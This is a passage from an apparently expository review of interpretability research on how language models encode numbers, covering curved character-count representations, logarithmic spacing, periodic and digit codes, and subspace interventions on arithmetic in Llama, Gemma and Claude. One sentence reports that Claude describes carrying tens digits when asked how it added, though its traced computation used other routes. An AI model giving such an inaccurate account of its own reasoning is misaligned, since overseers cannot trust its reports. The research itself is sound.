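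Dictionaries of different sizes produced latents with very similar ranges, which suggests that this division is not an accident of one training run. Exceptions included three latents that covered about the same counts, but one responded at every line width, another mainly in wide lines, and a third mainly near the end of a line.

### Why one dimension is too few and 150 are too many

If a model stored 150 counts along a straight line, it would need a fixed gap between neighbours large enough to tell them apart despite noise. Hidden states for large counts would then be much longer vectors than those for small counts, which causes problems elsewhere in the network. Models also rescale hidden states to a standard length before each computation, so mainly their angles matter. The directions to points on a line span at most 180 degrees, which leaves an average of at most about 1.2 degrees between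 neighbours.

Giving each count its own dimension would separate the counts perfectly, but it would use 150 dimensions for a single quantity. It would also make small errors as bad as large ones. If the model miscounts 42 characters as 43, the error does less harm when the two counts have similar hidden states.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Gurnee and colleagues explain its ripples by starting from the pattern of similarity that the model should want: high between neighbouring counts and zero between distant ones. They simplify the problem by placing the counts around a circle. If x is the angle between two counts, any such pattern is a sum of waves:

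s(x) = f₀ + f₁ cos x + f₂ cos 2x + …

Each wave takes up two dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine. A narrow peak needs many waves, but a model with five dimensions to spare can keep only the constant and two waves. With equal strength in each dimension, the similarity becomes

s(x) = (1 + 2 cos x + 2 cos 2x) / 5

The similarity between the vectors for two counts is 1 when the counts are identical, falls to −0.25 at about 105 degrees, and rises to 0.2 on the far side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound ringing, and they found it in Haiku's average hidden states, in their probes and in the directions of the ten latents. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the rest. These points also settled into a rippled curve.

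The explanation matters for periodic codes because it shows how waves can arise without digits. Their periods depend on the range of the quantity and the number of dimensions available, not on 2, 5 or 10, so a helix-like shape alone is not evidence of base-10 arithmetic. In Haiku, waves of this kind account for at most 10% less of the curve's variance than the same number of principal components. The fit is imperfect because the curve stretches as counts get larger.

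### Removing and changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses this curve. They first set the hidden state at a single early layer to zero along the largest principal components of the 150 averages. This made the model's predictions much worse where a line break came next and had little effect elsewhere.

They then changed the count in a passage about chemical elements. The current line had 42 characters and the maximum was 50, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit and Haiku predicted a line break. For a range of counts c, the researchers replaced the average for the original count with the average for c:

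h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this edit in three early layers and on the last two tokens, using a correspondingly smaller count for the earlier token. Changing the count altered the model's decision about the line break, even when the change was confined to the six dimensions. They compared the six dimensions with the full average, not with the linear probe's single direction, so the results do not show that one direction would have failed.

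The way Haiku detects the end of a line is stronger evidence that it needs the extra dimensions. Some attention heads compare the current count with the line width by taking a dot product. If both lay on straight lines, the dot product would multiply two numbers, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking when the count neared the width. With curves, a head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before this rotation, and almost 1 afterward for the pairs that the head matches.

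One such head is not enough, since its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Several heads with different offsets together give a clear reading. Later in the network, Haiku stores the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. Each of these two quantities lies along a curve that is only moderately bent, perhaps because it covers far fewer values than the character count does. The amount of curvature seems to vary with the range and precision that a task requires.

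T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on openly available models, again finds latents whose responses rise and then fall with position instead of rising steadily. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examines indentation, table columns and bracket nesting depth in three models. For bracket depth and table columns, the first principal component holds more than 90% of the variance in the middle to late layers. This doesn't establish a number line, because a single outlier can produce a dominant component that does little to order the other values. For brackets, depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and depth 0 lies apart from them. The bracket probe was at least 99% accurate on the tokens it was fitted to, but only 53 to 57% accurate on new ones.

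A model can represent numbers on a curve and still use a single direction for some tasks. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a Qwen model does this when it compares numbers. Haiku's character counts show that a high R² is compatible with a curved encoding, but they don't show that every task uses the curvature.

### Spacing with and without labels

An analysis that is not fitted to the labels has less freedom than a probe. AlQuabeh and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same models. They gave each model a prompt that repeated a few numbers and ended with a new number and an equals sign, such as "x=", then recorded the hidden state at that equals sign. They used the numbers from 1 to 20 and groups of numbers within about 20 of 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten.

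They then reduced the hidden states to a single dimension in two ways. PCA takes the first principal component and does not see the labels, while partial least squares, which Heinzerling and Inui used for birth years, is fitted to them. To measure the spacing, AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged the positions in each group and fitted the gap after group i with

gap = α·βⁱ

On an evenly spaced line, each gap between powers of ten is ten times the previous one, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, all the gaps are equal and β is 1. Below 1, the scale is even more compressed than a logarithm. The order column gives the rank correlation between positions and numbers, and the layers are those where each method captured the most variance:

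| Model | Order, PCA | β, PCA | Order, with labels | β, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

In every model, fitting to the labels makes the spacing look less compressed. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that the supervised method favours directions that match its evenly spaced target, and so distorts the spacing in the hidden states. They conclude that only PCA captures the compression, but by their own scale most of the supervised results are compressed too. A β of 2 means that positions grow roughly as n to the power 0.3, which is much closer to a logarithm than to a straight line. Only Mistral 7B reaches the value for even spacing,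 and its estimate is very uncertain.

PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which need not represent size. In Llama 3.1 8B that direction barely put the numbers in order, and in five of the six models it accounted for less than half of the variance. The choice of numbers is also a problem, because in groups around powers of ten, the number of digits alone puts most pairs in the right order.

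As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings of matching lengths, ranked as if the letters were base-26 digits. If the first component represents numerical size, it should not order these strings, and in GPT-2 Large it hardly did. But in Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B, the rank correlation was 0.89, nearly as high as for numbers. The letters accounted for a smaller share of the variance, so numbers do have extra structure, but in these two models the strong ordering of numbers may largely reflect their length.

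### Weber's law and the missing digits

Cacioli measured distances in the full hidden state instead of in a single dimension. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. His main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and he later added Qwen2.5 7B. He placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences, averaged the hidden states, and compared all 325 pairwise distances with two formulas:

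linear: |n₁ − n₂|  and  logarithmic: |log n₁ − log n₂|

The logarithmic formula corresponds to Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities grows in proportion to their size. In the layers of Llama 3 8B where it fitted best, its rank correlation with the measured distances was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear formula. It also fitted better than the linear formula at all 16 layers tested in the second half of both main models, and at the corresponding layers of Qwen. This is good evidence that distances between hidden states grow more slowly than differences in value.

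Cacioli notes that any smooth compression would give similar correlations, so the correlations do not establish that models store numbers along a logarithmic line. A place code whose ranges widen in proportion to the number would also produce them, as would a curve along which larger numbers lie closer together.

The results for durations and lengths are harder to interpret. Cacioli found logarithmic distances for them too, using phrases such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours". But phrases for the same duration in different units had less similar representations than phrases for different durations in the same unit. Since longer durations usually come with larger units, distances between the unit words could produce much of the logarithmic pattern. The registered plan called for a single-unit version in this case, but Cacioli did not run it.

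Cacioli's claim that digits matter much less than size also rests on an uneven comparison. He measures digit structure by the number of digits, so 275, 374 and 375 all have the same structure. The number of digits is a rough logarithm of the number, and across his 26 numbers its correlation with the true logarithm is 0.93. The analysis therefore compares a fine measure of size with a coarse one, and the fine measure can be expected to explain more.

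Nearly all of his larger numbers are multiples of ten, so they can hardly test the last digit, but their tens digits provide a partial test. On a digit circle, 20 is as far from 90 as from 50, since both are three steps away, while on a logarithmic scale 90 is much farther. The strong logarithmic fit makes it unlikely that digit circles dominate the distances. But even if circles accounted for only 1% of the squared distance between hidden states, a later layer could still read the last digit from them, provided that the noise in those directions was smaller still. A better test would use numbers of the same length and compare pairs that are equally far apart in value but differ in how many digits they share.

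Cacioli's interventions also give reason to doubt that a pattern in the distances shows what a model uses to compare numbers. In his planned test, the models compared numbers written in digits almost perfectly, so pushing the hidden state along a magnitude direction could hardly change the outcome. He then used harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". In Llama 3 8B, the push had a specific effect in early layers but hardly any where the logarithmic pattern is strongest. Even the early push shifted the probability of an answer by only 2.8 percentage points on average.

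In Mistral 7B, the contrast between layers was much smaller. Pushes were 2.85 times as strong as random ones at an early layer and 2.29 times as strong at a late one. The direction came from the probe that fitted 26 numbers perfectly, so it may not be the one the models use. The results show that clear spacing in a layer is a poor guide to whether that layer affects the answer, but late layers may still use magnitude in some other form.

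### Numbers compared as strings

To find out whether a model treats 375 and 325 as close because they share digits, a test has to include such pairs. Marjieh and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was the edit distance between the numbers as strings. The other was a logarithmic distance,

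d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

which for positive numbers is simply 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. For 331 and 357 it is 0.07, and for 331 and 231 it is 0.30. In some prompts, the researchers also marked the numbers as integers, with int(), or as strings, with str(), as in a programming language. The average R² values were:

| Prompt | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both |
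|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Marked as integers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Marked as strings | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

In plain prompts, size predicts the ratings much better than shared digits do, but edit distance still adds 0.12 to the R². On average, this agrees with Cacioli's ranking, here using a measure that does depend on which digits the numbers contain. But when the numbers were written in base 4, edit distance became the better predictor for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the ranking is not a fixed property of the models. Even in base 10, the two predictors were fairly close for GPT-4o, at 0.43 and 0.36. Edit distance also can't test for digit circles, because it counts changing a 3 to a 4 the same as changing a 3 to an 8.

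Ratings are answers, and the question is ambiguous, since 325 and 375 really are similar as strings. Marjieh and colleagues therefore also fitted linear probes to Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token before its rating. One probe predicted the logarithmic distance between the two numbers and the other their edit distance. They fitted each probe to 9,500 pairs and evaluated it on all pairs of numbers below 500:

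| Probe fitted to | Correlation with logarithmic distance | Correlation with edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic distance | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| Edit distance | 0.527 | 0.650 |

The two distances have a correlation of 0.266 with each other, so some overlap is unavoidable. If each probe predicted its own target with unrelated errors, its correlation with the other distance would be 0.24 for the logarithmic probe and 0.17 for the edit-distance probe. The measured correlations of 0.393 and 0.527 are well above these values, so the readings mix the two kinds of similarity. But the readings are taken just before the model outputs a rating. They show what the model has computed about the pair by that point, so they don't establish how it stored either number.

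Distances between stored vectors can depend even more on digits. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. It compared the similarity between vectors with numerical closeness and with two measures of string overlap, one based on characters and one on tokens. Similarity followed numerical closeness better than both overlap measures in only five models. A recent embedding model from Google had one of the strongest links to string overlap and one of the weakest to numerical distance. Embedding models are trained for a different objective than the chat models Cacioli tested, so these results do not contradict his measurements, but they show that a logarithmic layout is not inevitable.

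Marjieh and colleagues tested whether string similarity leads to wrong decisions. They asked for a compound at 785 parts per million and offered two test tubes, one at 685, which shares two digits with the target, and one at 791, which is much closer in value. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 36.9% of such cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 11.4%. With five-digit concentrations, the rates rose to 47.0% and 19.0%.

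A model's similarity ratings for two numbers are an unreliable guide to how it will compare them when a task depends on their size. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings followed size closely, with an R² of 0.78, against 0.11 for edit distance. Shared digits had a much larger influence on GPT-4o's ratings, yet GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes and was wrong in only 0.02% of the three-digit cases and 0.41% of the five-digit ones.

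## Which encoding the model uses when it calculates

According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It gets most questions of this kind right. The model also arranges the months on a circle, a pattern Engels and colleagues found in language models, and it could reach the same answer by moving half a turn from August, but the paper reports that it doesn't use the circle this way.

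Finding the circle of months with a probe doesn't show whether the model uses it. Researchers can test this with interchange interventions, but they first have to know which part of the hidden state to replace.

### Finding a subspace by changing the answer

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds that part by training. The researcher names a quantity that the model might compute on the way to its answer, such as the starting month, and then pairs up prompts. Suppose the first prompt is "What month is two months after April?" and the second is "What month is six months after October?" Moving only the starting month from the second prompt to the first should change the model's answer to December, two months after October. Moving only the offset should change it to October, and moving the finished answer should change it to April.

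DAS then searches for k directions that hold the quantity. These directions have length one, are at right angles to one another, and form the columns of a matrix R. The edit replaces the first prompt's hidden state h₁ with

h′ = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where h₂ is the hidden state from the second prompt at the same layer. Rᵀh lists the positions of a hidden state h along the k directions. The edit therefore gives h₁ the same positions as h₂ along these directions and leaves everything else alone. The remaining layers run on h′, and the training adjusts R to make the predicted answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe, by contrast, takes no account of what the model answers.

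The score is the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search did not use. For months, random guessing would score about 8%.

DAS adjusts so many numbers that it could find directions that control the answer even though the model does not normally use them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a matrix R with eight columns has 32,768 entries. Feucht and colleagues fitted it to 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512 others, all built from prompts that the model answers correctly. The months task has only about 190 such prompts, so the test pairs are mostly new combinations of prompts already used in fitting. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* also cites earlier warnings that such subspace edits can have illusory effects or create hidden states that the model would never produce on its own. The evidence is stronger if a subspace also works on a task it was not fitted to.

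### From August to 14

Feucht and colleagues studied questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, along with plain sums of two numbers up to 100. They ran DAS separately for each task on the last token of the prompt. These are the best scores at layer 18, just before and just after the MLP, for subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
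|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In calculations with months, the score for the starting point drops by about 80 points after the MLP runs, and the answer can be edited instead, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs. In plain sums, the two numbers are harder to separate, but their total appears at the same place.

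These scores do not show whether the model stores the answer after layer 18 as a month or a number, so the researchers moved it between tasks, using the subspaces of both tasks together. When they moved the answer to "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such edits succeeded about as often as the model normally gets questions with sums of that size right. When they moved the answer to "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14. It also gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both mean March, and these edits never made it name a month.

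More than 60% of the edits from months to plain sums gave the expected total, but only if we count answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that calculations with months never require the hundreds place. This error fits both codes that use circles. A periodic code cannot distinguish 14 from 114 if all its periods divide 100, and a digit code could leave the hundreds digit unset. On a magnitude direction, 114 would be far from 14.

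The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds numbers instead of rotating the circle of months. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the sum was 12 or below, but only 55% of the time when the sum was higher. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so rotation should not cause this difference. The model often had the right sum even when it named the wrong month. When the researchers moved the answers to such questions into plain sums, the correct total, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", appeared in 63% of cases.

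Probes detect the circle of months on the word "August" in every layer. On the last token, they do not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum is available. The probes used only the five largest principal components, so they could have missed a smaller circle. But together with the edits, the delay suggests that the model converts the sum to a month only in these later layers.

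The evidence for weekdays is weaker. To predict the results of moving answers between tasks, the researchers had to count Monday as 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, they counted Saturday as 0. They chose both numberings to fit the results, and they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

### The periods of the sum

The next step was to determine how the model represents the 14. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes to plain sums a + b, with one pair of probes for each period T from 1 to 150:

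sin(2π(a + b)/T)  and  cos(2π(a + b)/T)

The probes reliably detected periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, though the signal for long periods was spread over many neighbouring periods. The same probes detected circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in questions about months, even though months repeat in a cycle of 12.

Period 20 helps to distinguish a periodic code from separate digits. A number's position on this circle depends on its tens and units digits in combination, but a linear probe can only add a contribution from each digit. If the hidden state held only separate digits, with a direction for every value of each digit, the best probe would account for 80% of the variance of the sine but only 2% of the variance of the cosine, for evenly distributed sums. The readings would form two clumps, one for even tens digits and one for odd, instead of a circle. Feucht and colleagues report circular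 patterns, so the model seems to represent the sum as a whole by layer 18, and not only digit by digit.

They then used these probes to change answers about months. For "four months after March" the sum is 7. To change it to n′ = 6, which should give June, they set the angle on each circle to θ = 2πn′/T:

h′ = h + (α·r·sin θ − s)·w_s + (α·r·cos θ − c)·w_c

Here s and c are the current readings of the sine and cosine probes, w_s and w_c are unit vectors in the probes' directions, and r = √(s² + c²) is the distance from the centre of the circle. With α = 1, the formula is meant to move the sum around the circle without changing r.

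On average, the edit shifted probability to the intended month, weekday or hour. The probes were trained only on plain sums, so this is good evidence that the tasks share these directions. But the researchers amplified the signal to ten times its natural size (α = 10), and even then the edit largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". Levy and Geva needed a factor of 19 to edit digits. Tests with an amplified signal show that later layers respond to the circles, but not how much the answer normally depends on them.

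### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The neurons provide evidence at natural signal strength. Feucht and colleagues looked in the MLP of layer 18 for neurons whose output weights point largely into the DAS subspace for the answer to plain sums. They found 28, or 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Most of them also write to the subspaces for months, weekdays and hours. The table gives the model's accuracy when they set either these neurons or all the others in the MLP to zero:

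| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons at zero | All others at zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

A few neurons thus do most of this MLP's computation on sums. The researchers could sort them by period, since each neuron's activation rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Its output weights point into the plane that the probes had found for that period. *Modular Arithmetic* reported that changing single digits in Llama 3 8B took about 60% of the neurons in a layer. The methods differ, but this MLP's neurons seem to divide more neatly by period than by digit.

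Goodfire, the company behind much of this research, works through 6 + 8 in its explainer *a geometric calculator*. Dividing the sum, 14, by 2, 5 and 10 leaves remainders of 0, 4 and 4, which the model can compute in parallel, without carrying. These remainders don't determine the month, since 4, 14 and 24 share all three but correspond to April, February and December. The model needs the longer periods to tell them apart. For weekdays, however, Feucht and colleagues found that mainly periods 2, 5 and 10 matter. These cannot distinguish a sum of 4 from a sum of 14, which fall on different days, so the account of weekdays must be incomplete.

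Some of these neurons also appear to do the multiplication that adding angles requires, and that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in a Llama MLP multiplies two readings of the hidden state:

output = f(g·h) × (u·h) × d

where g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, f is a fixed curve and d holds its output weights. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the offset. In one neuron, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. On plain sums, all the neurons mix the two numbers in both readings, so the multiplication is less clear in ordinary addition than in questions about time.

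Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Setting just these two to zero shifts probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, such as January and March for "six months after August". In GPT-2 XL, the short waves track parity.

### Periodic directions in Llama and Gemma

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of code in Gemma 4 12B, an open model that accepts text and images. They gave it additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, as text or as an image. Gemma writes one digit per token, and they counted an edit as a success only if the model then wrote every digit of the predicted number.

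The researchers used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace for each combination of format and operation, at layer 43 of 48 on the last token before the answer. Replacing the contents of the subspace produced the predicted number in 69 to 86% of cases. They chose 22 dimensions because this was the smallest size they tried that kept at least 90% of the accuracy of a 32-dimensional subspace in all four tasks.

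Gemma's hidden states also form a visible circle of period 10, which appears at layer 35 and is clear by layer 38. To test whether the model uses such circles, the researchers sorted the directions in the subspace by how closely they align with periodic components and then replaced only the first 11. They did the same in Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the whole subspace | 16 | 22 |
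| Effect recovered by the 11 most periodic | 84% | 23% |
| Effect recovered by the rest | little | 7% |
| Average squared cosine of those 11 with the periodic directions | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Edits of the circles alone that produce the intended number | 52% | about 5%, near chance |

Juan and colleagues conclude that periodic components are a sign of Gemma's arithmetic but not the directions it calculates with. The contrast with Llama is probably real, since editing the circles directly also failed in Gemma at every layer and position they tried. But the gap between 84% and 23% exaggerates it. Eleven directions make up over two-thirds of the subspace in Llama but only half of it in Gemma. Llama also writes these numbers as a single token, while Gemma has to get two digits right in succession, so a set of directions that controls only one digit scores close to zero. Even Llama's 11 directions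 align only loosely with the periodic components.

### The current digit and the next one

Gemma's output layer scores each digit by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that digit's vector. Only the differences between the ten digit vectors affect which digit scores highest, and these differences span nine dimensions. Juan and colleagues therefore rotated the basis of the subspace spanned by Gemma's 22 directions, separating nine directions that can directly change which digit scores highest from 13 that cannot.

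The nine directions select the digit that the model is about to write. Replacing only these gave the new first digit a probability of 94.7%, compared with 14.0% for replacing only the other 13. A linear map could still identify numbers from the 13. The researchers fitted a map between the four tasks on 80 of the 100 possible results and used it to match the other 20. It picked the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 13 random directions that the output layer also cannot read.

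To find out what the 13 directions do, the researchers combined parts of two numbers with the same first digit. In a sum such as 17 + 14, they took the nine directions from a calculation that gave 52 and the 13 from one that gave 57. The model wrote 57 in 69.2% of cases and 52 in 3.7%. When both sets came from 52, it wrote 52 in 79.9% of cases.

In a separate test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit and made no further edits. The model's top choice for the second digit came from the 13 directions 77.6% of the time. The edited token could influence this choice only through attention, and the effect appeared at layer 45, shortly after the edited layer.

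When the edits took the nine directions from 52 and the 13 directions from 67, the most common outcome was 57, in 51.6% of cases. The tens digit came from 52 and the units digit from 67, which shows that the 13 directions control the units digit. This is a narrower claim than Juan and colleagues' inference that Gemma works out the whole answer first and then outputs it digit by digit. Results below 100 have only one digit after the first, so longer answers would test that inference better.

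A subspace can also have the same structure in two tasks but lie along different directions. When the researchers fitted a subspace to an operation in text and applied it to the same operation in images, or the reverse, it recovered only 53.2% of the effect on average. Rotating and rescaling the subspace raised this to 91.4%. In Llama, by contrast, probes fitted to plain sums worked on questions about months without any adjustment.

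A second model, Ministral 3 14B, shows the same division between current and later digits. But even its full 32-dimensional subspaces produced the predicted number only 30 to 40% of the time, so much of its calculation must take place outside them.

### A rough sum and a last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once, according to Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The study uses a cross-layer transcoder to break down the MLPs' computation into sparse latents, then draws an attribution graph to trace how these latents affect one another and the answer on a particular prompt.

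Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One adds approximate values, such as "about 36" and "about 60", and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. Neither route adds the tens digits and carries a one, although Claude describes that method when asked how it got the answer.

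The long and short waves that Zhou and colleagues filtered out of GPT-2 XL have similarly separate roles. But Haiku's two routes would also fit a magnitude direction for the estimate and a digit circle for the last digit, so they show what information Haiku combines without showing how it stores each part. The Haiku result fits less well with a model that uses only separate digits, because such a model would need a carry to get from 8 tens to 9.

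Gemma seems to go through similar stages when it multiplies. Juan and colleagues found layers where a probe with a long period could recover a product's approximate size but a classifier could not yet identify the exact product. At those layers, the right product was often among the classifier's leading candidates but not ranked first.

### A cleaner helix that barely helps

If a model calculates with circles or a helix, removing the noise from them should improve its answers. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the months task, using sums up to 96, and the line-breaking task of Gurnee and colleagues. For the line-breaking task, the model represents the number of characters so far on a curve that resembles a helix.

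For each task, the researchers trained small sets of extra weights in two ways. One set learned from the correct answers. The other never saw an answer and learned only to bring the hidden states closer to ideal circles or an ideal helix. The researchers then ran the original model and replaced only the part of its hidden state that lies in those circles or that helix with the cleaner version from a trained model:

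| | Average error in line breaks, in characters | Accuracy on months |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 36.3% |
| Trained on answers | 4.6 | 71.9% |
| Trained on the ideal shape | 7.3 | 73.3% |
| Original model with the cleaner part inserted | 12.9 | 37.3% |

Training toward the ideal shape helped nearly as much as training on answers or, for months, slightly more. Inserting the cleaner shape by itself barely helped. For months, a random subspace of the same size did just as well.

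The helix may still matter. Removing the three largest principal components of the character count at layer 5 sharply increased the error, while removing three random directions had little or no effect, so the model needs information in this subspace. But noise around the ideal helix does not seem to cause most of its mistakes. Training on answers cut the error by two-thirds but raised the share of variance that an ideal helix explains only from 0.69 to 0.73, so most of the benefit must come from changes elsewhere in the hidden state. In tests with months, most of the improvement could be recovered by inserting the 16 directions along which the trained and original models differed most.

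On the months task, extra weights helped Llama 3.1 8B only when the researchers trained them in roughly the first half of the layers, where they fixed nearly all the errors on sums from 25 to 36. They made little difference in later layers, where the model should convert the sum to a month. If the model computes the right sum and fails only at that conversion, a cleaner input to the sum should not help. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* calls the result surprising, and it suggests that later layers depend on more than the sum's position on the circles.

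### What the edits imply for each encoding

A single magnitude direction is the least likely basis for exact calculation. Feucht and colleagues tested subspaces of one or more dimensions, and the largest usually worked best. In Gemma, even 16 dimensions were too few by the researchers' standard in two of the four tasks. Approximate size still matters, as Haiku's estimate shows. When Llama could use only the 28 selected neurons, most of its errors occurred in sums of large numbers, probably because the selection had missed some neurons with long periods. A direction that tracks size could therefore be part of the calculation without being precise enough to give the exact answer.

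The evidence that a model uses separate digits is strongest near the output of a model that writes one digit at a time. Gemma's nine readable directions hold the current digit, and the edits could combine it with the units digit of another number. The ten digits need not lie on a circle, since nine dimensions are enough to keep them all equally far apart. These results don't show that Gemma adds digit by digit in earlier layers.

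The best-supported account is that models calculate with periodic codes, but most of the evidence comes from addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not extend to other models. They also tested only questions that count forward, not questions such as which month is four months before July or how many months separate two dates. Multiplication in Gemma looks different, since the final product is harder to control than a sum and the directions that hold intermediate results change from layer to layer.

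We cannot yet tell from comparing Llama and Gemma why periodic directions matter more in one than in the other, because the models differ in training, size and how many digits they write at once. Gemma's subspace also comes from near the end of the network, while Llama adds its numbers around the middle. To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether they use single-digit or three-digit tokens, and edit both at the layer where the sum first appears.

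## Years and places recalled from names

Llama 3.1 8B turns "August" into something like the number 8 before it adds six months, even though the word contains no digits. Names such as "Cleopatra" and "Lisbon" contain no digits either, so if the model stores a year of death or a latitude digit by digit, it has to build the digits itself. It may not do so until it prepares to write an answer. Most of the evidence for digit codes and periodic codes comes from written numbers, and it applies to recalled quantities only if models build these codes for names too.

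### What each encoding predicts

The table compares a year in the text, a person born in that year whose birth year the model can recall, and a city's latitude in whole degrees.

| Encoding | "1968" in the text | Name of a person born in 1968 | "Lisbon" (38° N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude direction | Next to 1967 and 1969 | Next to people born in 1967 and 1969 | Next to Athens (37°) |
| Digit code | As close to 1868 and 1978 as to 1967 | As close to people born in 1868 and 1978 as to those born in 1967 | As close to Delhi (28°) and Munich (48°) as to Athens |
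| Periodic code (2, 5, 10, 100) with a line | Same circles as 1868, different place on the line | Same circles as people born in 1868 | Same short-period circles as Delhi and Munich |
| Place code | Shares units with nearby years | Shares units with people of the same period | Shares units with nearby places |

The digit code's predictions for names look odd, especially for latitude. It would group Lisbon with Delhi because their latitudes, about 39°N and 29°N, end in the same digit, but that grouping is of little use to a model. A model could also combine the encodings, with a rough date represented at the name and digits only near the answer.

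### Curves from word counts

Representations of years and places can lie on smooth curves even when the model has no access to digits. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such curves for static word vectors, which depend only on how often words appear near each other. Training treats each year as a single word, so it doesn't use the digits in "1968".

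For two words i and j, let

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ·Pⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of nearby word pairs that consist of i and j, and Pᵢ·Pⱼ is the share expected by chance. Training looks for vectors whose dot products match these values, so that wᵢ·wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ.

Karkada and colleagues then assume a symmetry: M depends only on how far apart two years are, so 1850 and 1860 attract each other as strongly as 1950 and 1960. If x is a year's position on a scale from −1 to 1, then

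Mᵢⱼ = C(|xᵢ − xⱼ|)

Sines and cosines produce dot products of this kind, because

cos(k·xᵢ)·cos(k·xⱼ) + sin(k·xᵢ)·sin(k·xⱼ) = cos(k·(xᵢ − xⱼ))

depends only on the gap. For months, which repeat, C is a sum of such waves and the vectors lie on a stack of circles. Years have a beginning and an end, which changes the waves slightly. In Wikipedia, C falls roughly as exp(−d/σ) with the gap d, where σ sets the speed of the fall. The principal components are then

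a₁·sin(k₁x), a₂·cos(k₂x), a₃·sin(k₃x), …  with  aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

after each wave has its mean removed and its length set to one. The strength aₙ falls as the frequency kₙ rises, so slow waves dominate. The first component rises over most of the range, the second bends the line into an arc, and the later ones add ripples.

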